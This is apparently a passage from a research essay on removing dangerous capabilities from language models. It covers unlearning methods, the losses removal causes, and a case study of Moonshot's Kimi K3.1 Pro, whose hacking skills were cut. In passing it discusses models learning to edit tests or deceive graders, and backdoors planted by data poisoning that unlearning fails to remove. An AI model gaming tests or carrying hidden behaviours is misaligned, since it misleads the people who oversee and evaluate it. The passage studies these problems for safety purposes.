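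A method like GRAM should take less training time than filtering if a developer wants several versions of a model, such as one with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Training five filtered versions of the Olmo model would take about 235 days, whereas a method like GRAM should need one run of roughly 47 days. Four modules give 16 combinations, so the saving grows with the number of topics. But GRAM can't be added to a model that has finished pretraining, and a developer who needs only one version gains much less from it.

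MCU and CIR made unlearning more durable mainly by changing where it acts, so more computing isn't the only way to gain durability. In the methods that use a lot of computing, the final model, or most of it, never learns the unwanted material directly. The computing is used to build the wanted abilities without that material.

Results so far suggest that removing knowledge durably gets easier as models grow. Roland and colleagues compared filtering, GRAM and LoRA in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the removed topic, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap.

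However, this gap is measured in training time. A filtered model scores 0.5 if it predicts virology text as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training. A large model can therefore score lower than a small one and still know more virology, and the larger models were better at the removed topics in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more to someone worried about what a model can help with.

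The largest of these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that nobody has tested GRAM at that scale or in a production training pipeline. Its experiments also measured how well models predict text, not what they can do with it. Roland and colleagues do not settle how to train a modular model to follow instructions, and this training could spread knowledge from one part of the network to another. Some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that a sufficiently capable model could work them out from what remains.

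## What else is lost when a capability is removed

Premise 5 claims that developers can remove old structure and that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. The computing time this takes is easy to measure, but the abilities the model loses are harder to measure.

### Four losses

Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of which combinations of drugs are lethal. The model could get worse in four ways:

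1. It loses the target ability, which has good uses too. A hospital pharmacist can no longer ask it which combinations to avoid.
2. It suffers collateral loss, which is damage to nearby abilities that share weights with the target. For example, its advice on ordinary doses becomes less accurate.
3. It loses derived abilities, which it had built on the removed material. If the lethal cases taught it how one drug slows the breakdown of another, it may get worse at predicting mild interactions as well.
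4. It loses the ability to recognise the danger. When a user mentions taking two of these drugs together, it gives no warning.

A perfect removal method would produce the same model as retraining without the material. That model would still have learned about ordinary doses from other texts, so there would be no collateral loss, but it would never have developed the derived abilities.

Dual use and entanglement are separate problems. Knowledge is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm. It is entangled if the same weights also support other abilities. A list of lethal combinations is dual-use but may not be very entangled. The habit of editing tests has no good use, but it may share many weights with ordinary programming.

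The alignment tax is a separate effect, a general drop in performance from safety training that can occur without any loss of knowledge. A model that refuses too readily will score badly on harmless medical questions even though it knows the answers, and a better prompt or a little retraining may recover them. The tax can also be very small. After He et al. used SFT to stop GPT-OSS-20B from cheating, its accuracy on ordinary questions was within half a point of the original model's.

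### How much is known about each loss

A drop in the model's score on the target ability measures both how well the removal worked and how much useful ability was lost. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, RMU halved a Llama model's score on cybersecurity questions, and a security analyst would need those answers as much as an attacker would.

How much else a model loses depends heavily on the method. When RMU was used to remove cybersecurity knowledge from a model, it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points. MLP Breaking with CIR removed more of the cybersecurity knowledge from the same model and lowered the score hardly at all. Methods for unlearning deprecated library calls also ranged from doing almost no damage to leaving the model hardly able to program.

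However, general tests can miss damage to knowledge closely related to the removed capability. If 5% of a test's questions concern computer networks and the model's accuracy on those falls by 40 points, its total score falls by only two points.

Damage can also build up. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) points out that when removal requests arrive one after another, each removal starts from a model that earlier ones have already damaged. If each removal preserved 99% of the model's general ability, 50 in a row would leave about 60%.

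The evidence on the loss of derived abilities is indirect, because measuring that loss properly requires retraining a model without the material. The closest case is Elpelt and colleagues' "Reusers", the small networks that learned a second task more slowly after losing part of the first.

Barez and colleagues argue, without measuring the effect, that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognize similar flaws in new code, including code it writes itself. Safety mechanisms may therefore need some of the knowledge that a developer wants to remove. Kenneth Li's experiments offer related evidence, since training a model on more toxic text made its toxicity easier to control.

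A model may also fail to detect that the knowledge is missing. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that even a properly retrained model may give plausible but false answers, because it lacks the facts needed to correct them. In the drug example, it might tell a user that a lethal combination is safe.

Recognising a danger usually takes less knowledge than creating it. A model can warn against combining two drugs without knowing the fatal dose, so a developer could remove knowledge of the dose and keep the warning. A provider could also leave recognition to a separate model that keeps the full knowledge and only screens conversations. This wouldn't help with an openly released model, because users can run it without the screening model.

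### The derived-ability dilemma

The retraining standard makes the loss of derived abilities compulsory. As Yoon and colleagues explain, a model that truly matches one retrained without the forget set must also lack whatever those data taught it indirectly. If $C(M)$ is how well a model $M$ performs some wider skill, then in the earlier notation perfect unlearning costs

$$\text{derived loss}=C(A(D))-C(A(D\setminus S))$$

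In their example, a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model, without permission, and later has to remove what the model learned from it. Suppose the trained model solves 60% of a set of new problems, and a model retrained without the disputed data would solve 40%. Proper unlearning must then lower the model's score by 20 percentage points. A model that refuses every question in the disputed data but still solves 60% of the new problems has kept the skill it gained from that data. If the model could learn much the same skill from other training data, though, the retrained model might solve 58%, and the loss would be only two points.

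The developer must therefore choose between losing a useful ability and failing to meet the retraining standard. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method that keeps the ability can be valuable, but they would not call it unlearning.

For a legal duty to delete data, this strictness makes sense, because the developer had no right to the benefit. In alignment, where a developer wants to remove the habit of editing tests but not the programming skill learned with it, a better standard would be a model trained on honest solutions to the same tasks in place of the dishonest ones:

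$$A\big((D\setminus S)\cup S'\big)$$

where $S'$ is the set of honest solutions. Such a model would lack the habit but could still have the skill, so the dilemma largely disappears if someone can write the replacements. It remains for dangerous knowledge, where no harmless replacement teaches the same thing.

Sometimes a developer wants to remove the derived effect itself. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that give a model a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning often failed to remove this behaviour when the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples, across several kinds of attack and model. Current methods may therefore spare useful derived abilities because they remove too little.

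### Rebuilding a dangerous ability from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on removal. A single fact may be stored in a fairly definite place in a network, but an ability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, and each piece may be harmless. A model that has unlearned known exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) might write new ones using basic programming concepts. Similarly, after unlearning one way to make a toxic chemical, a model might work out another, and the new method could be harder to detect.

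To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of programming and chemistry as well. Removal therefore either destroys useful knowledge or leaves the danger in place. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is better suited to privacy, where the target is a known set of records, than to controlling abilities.

How strong this argument is depends on how easily a model can fill the gaps. Suppose a dangerous task needs $m$ pieces of knowledge that the developer has removed, and the model can work out each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. Then

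$$\Pr[\text{all recovered}]=r^m$$

If $r$ is 0.9, the model still has a 59% chance after the developer removes five pieces, and the developer would have to remove 44 to bring that chance below 1%. If $r$ is 0.1, removing two pieces lowers the chance to 1%.

Software is probably nearer the first case, because a program's source code contains most of what someone needs to find its flaws. Some laboratory methods may be nearer the second, because people discovered them by trial and error and a model can't easily deduce them. The models that researchers pretrained without dual-use biology in 2025 fit this view. They stayed resistant through thousands of steps of retraining on related text, and might not have if general ability filled such gaps easily. But they were small, and $r$ should rise as models become more capable, so a removal that works on one model may fail on its successor.

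The argument also sets too high a standard, because removal can be useful even when it is incomplete. If rebuilding an ability takes an expert's guidance, removal still stops non-experts, who may be the people the model would have helped most. Barez and colleagues themselves see a role for unlearning as one safeguard among several. Their argument does rule out treating a list of deleted topics as proof that the ability is gone.

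### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported a rare comparison of a large model with and without such a cut. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 3 trillion parameters. At launch it was available only through Moonshot's own services, but the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot did not want the open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

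According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. It traced the skill to security tasks in RL and to security material in the mid-training data, which a model learns from between pretraining and post-training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run arbitrary code. It had three attempts at each task.

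The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The share of the new generation's gain that Moonshot gave up was therefore

$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}\approx 0.17$$

or about a sixth. Scores near 100% compress differences, and the share of tasks left unsolved doubled from 9.5% to 19%, so a sixth may understate the effect. Even so, extra attempts could make up much of the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts and the other version in about 54%. A fourth attempt would then take the released model to 89%, and a fifth to 94%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this, but an attacker who has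 downloaded the weights can make as many as they can afford.

General ability may have rebuilt the skill, as Barez and colleagues would predict, and some of the evidence fits. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports independent tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on practical tasks. K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro scored 67%. An agent that has become much better at reading code, running tests and correcting its mistakes will probably also be better at writing exploits.

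But Moonshot started with a model that had some knowledge of security. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The cuts that Maier describes applied to mid-training and RL, so security knowledge from pretraining presumably remained. The filter may also have missed some material. The new model may therefore have learned to use its existing knowledge better, without relearning anything that had been removed.

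K3 also provides some evidence that general ability is not enough to make a model good at offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at these tasks. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since a model that learns from another's outputs may see little material about them. If so, missing data can hold a skill back for a while. K3.1 Pro's 81% suggests that missing data matters less as general ability grows, although the two results come from different tests.

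A relearning test would help separate these explanations. Researchers could fine-tune the released weights on security material and count the examples needed to reach 90.5%. If a few hundred were enough, the model would have missed little more than practice because of the cuts. If it needed about as much data as Moonshot had removed, it would have missed something that general ability could not supply.

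### What the cuts did for attackers and defenders

Moonshot argues that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that are rarely reviewed. People have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it, so the cuts could have hurt defenders too.

The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures how well agents find and fix vulnerabilities. Franzen reports scores of 41% for K3 and 64% for K3.1 Pro, so defenders did get a better tool than K3. The comparison doesn't include a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts, so we don't know how much better that version would have been.

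K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit test (81% to 85.7%) but higher on the Cyber Index (64% to 57%). This is weak evidence that the cuts reduced offensive skill more than defensive skill, because the two models differ in many other ways and the tests may have used different versions of V4.1-Flash.

Removing a skill from one model also prevents little misuse when another model with the same skill is available on the same terms. An attacker who wanted an open model for writing exploits could choose DeepSeek's, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

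The cuts make more sense as a way to slow the spread of new abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier (Import AI, 2026). During those months, defenders with access to the closed models can look for flaws and fix them. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that such abilities should spread gradually. Even a modest cut could help preserve that delay, but only if other open developers also hold back.

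### Whether removal is worth it

Removal is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the four losses together:

$$\rho M> L_{\text{target}}+L_{\text{collateral}}+L_{\text{derived}}+L_{\text{recognition}}$$

Here $M$ is the expected harm from misuse if the developer removes nothing, and $\rho$ is the share of that harm that removal prevents. Nobody can estimate most of these terms precisely, but answering some questions helps a lot in deciding whether the benefit of removal outweighs what is lost.

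Both sides of the inequality depend on how separable the target is from the model's other abilities. When an ability consists mostly of general skill, as exploit writing seems to, $\rho$ is small because the model can rebuild what it has lost, and removing more damages ordinary programming. A laboratory protocol that appears in few texts and that few other abilities depend on is a much better candidate for removal. So is a habit like editing tests, if a developer can show the model honest solutions to the same tasks.

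The loss depends just as much on who needs the ability. Every software company needs to find flaws in its own code, whereas very few people need detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Nobody needs a model to have a disposition to deceive graders, so removing that disposition is no loss in itself.

If a single successful misuse could kill thousands of people, removing the capability may be justified even when it prevents only a small share of attempts and makes the model noticeably worse at biology. The same loss would be hard to defend if misuse mostly caused repairable damage. In both cases, only the harm this model would add counts, given what attackers can already get elsewhere.

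A developer should compare removal with restricted access as well as with doing nothing. Barez and colleagues argue that dual-use knowledge needs access controls, because information that is dangerous for most people to have may be essential to a few. A developer that publishes its weights can't control who uses them, but it could publish a filtered version and keep the unfiltered one on its own servers for approved security teams. That would spare defenders much of the loss, but it wouldn't help those whose code is too sensitive to send to someone else's servers.
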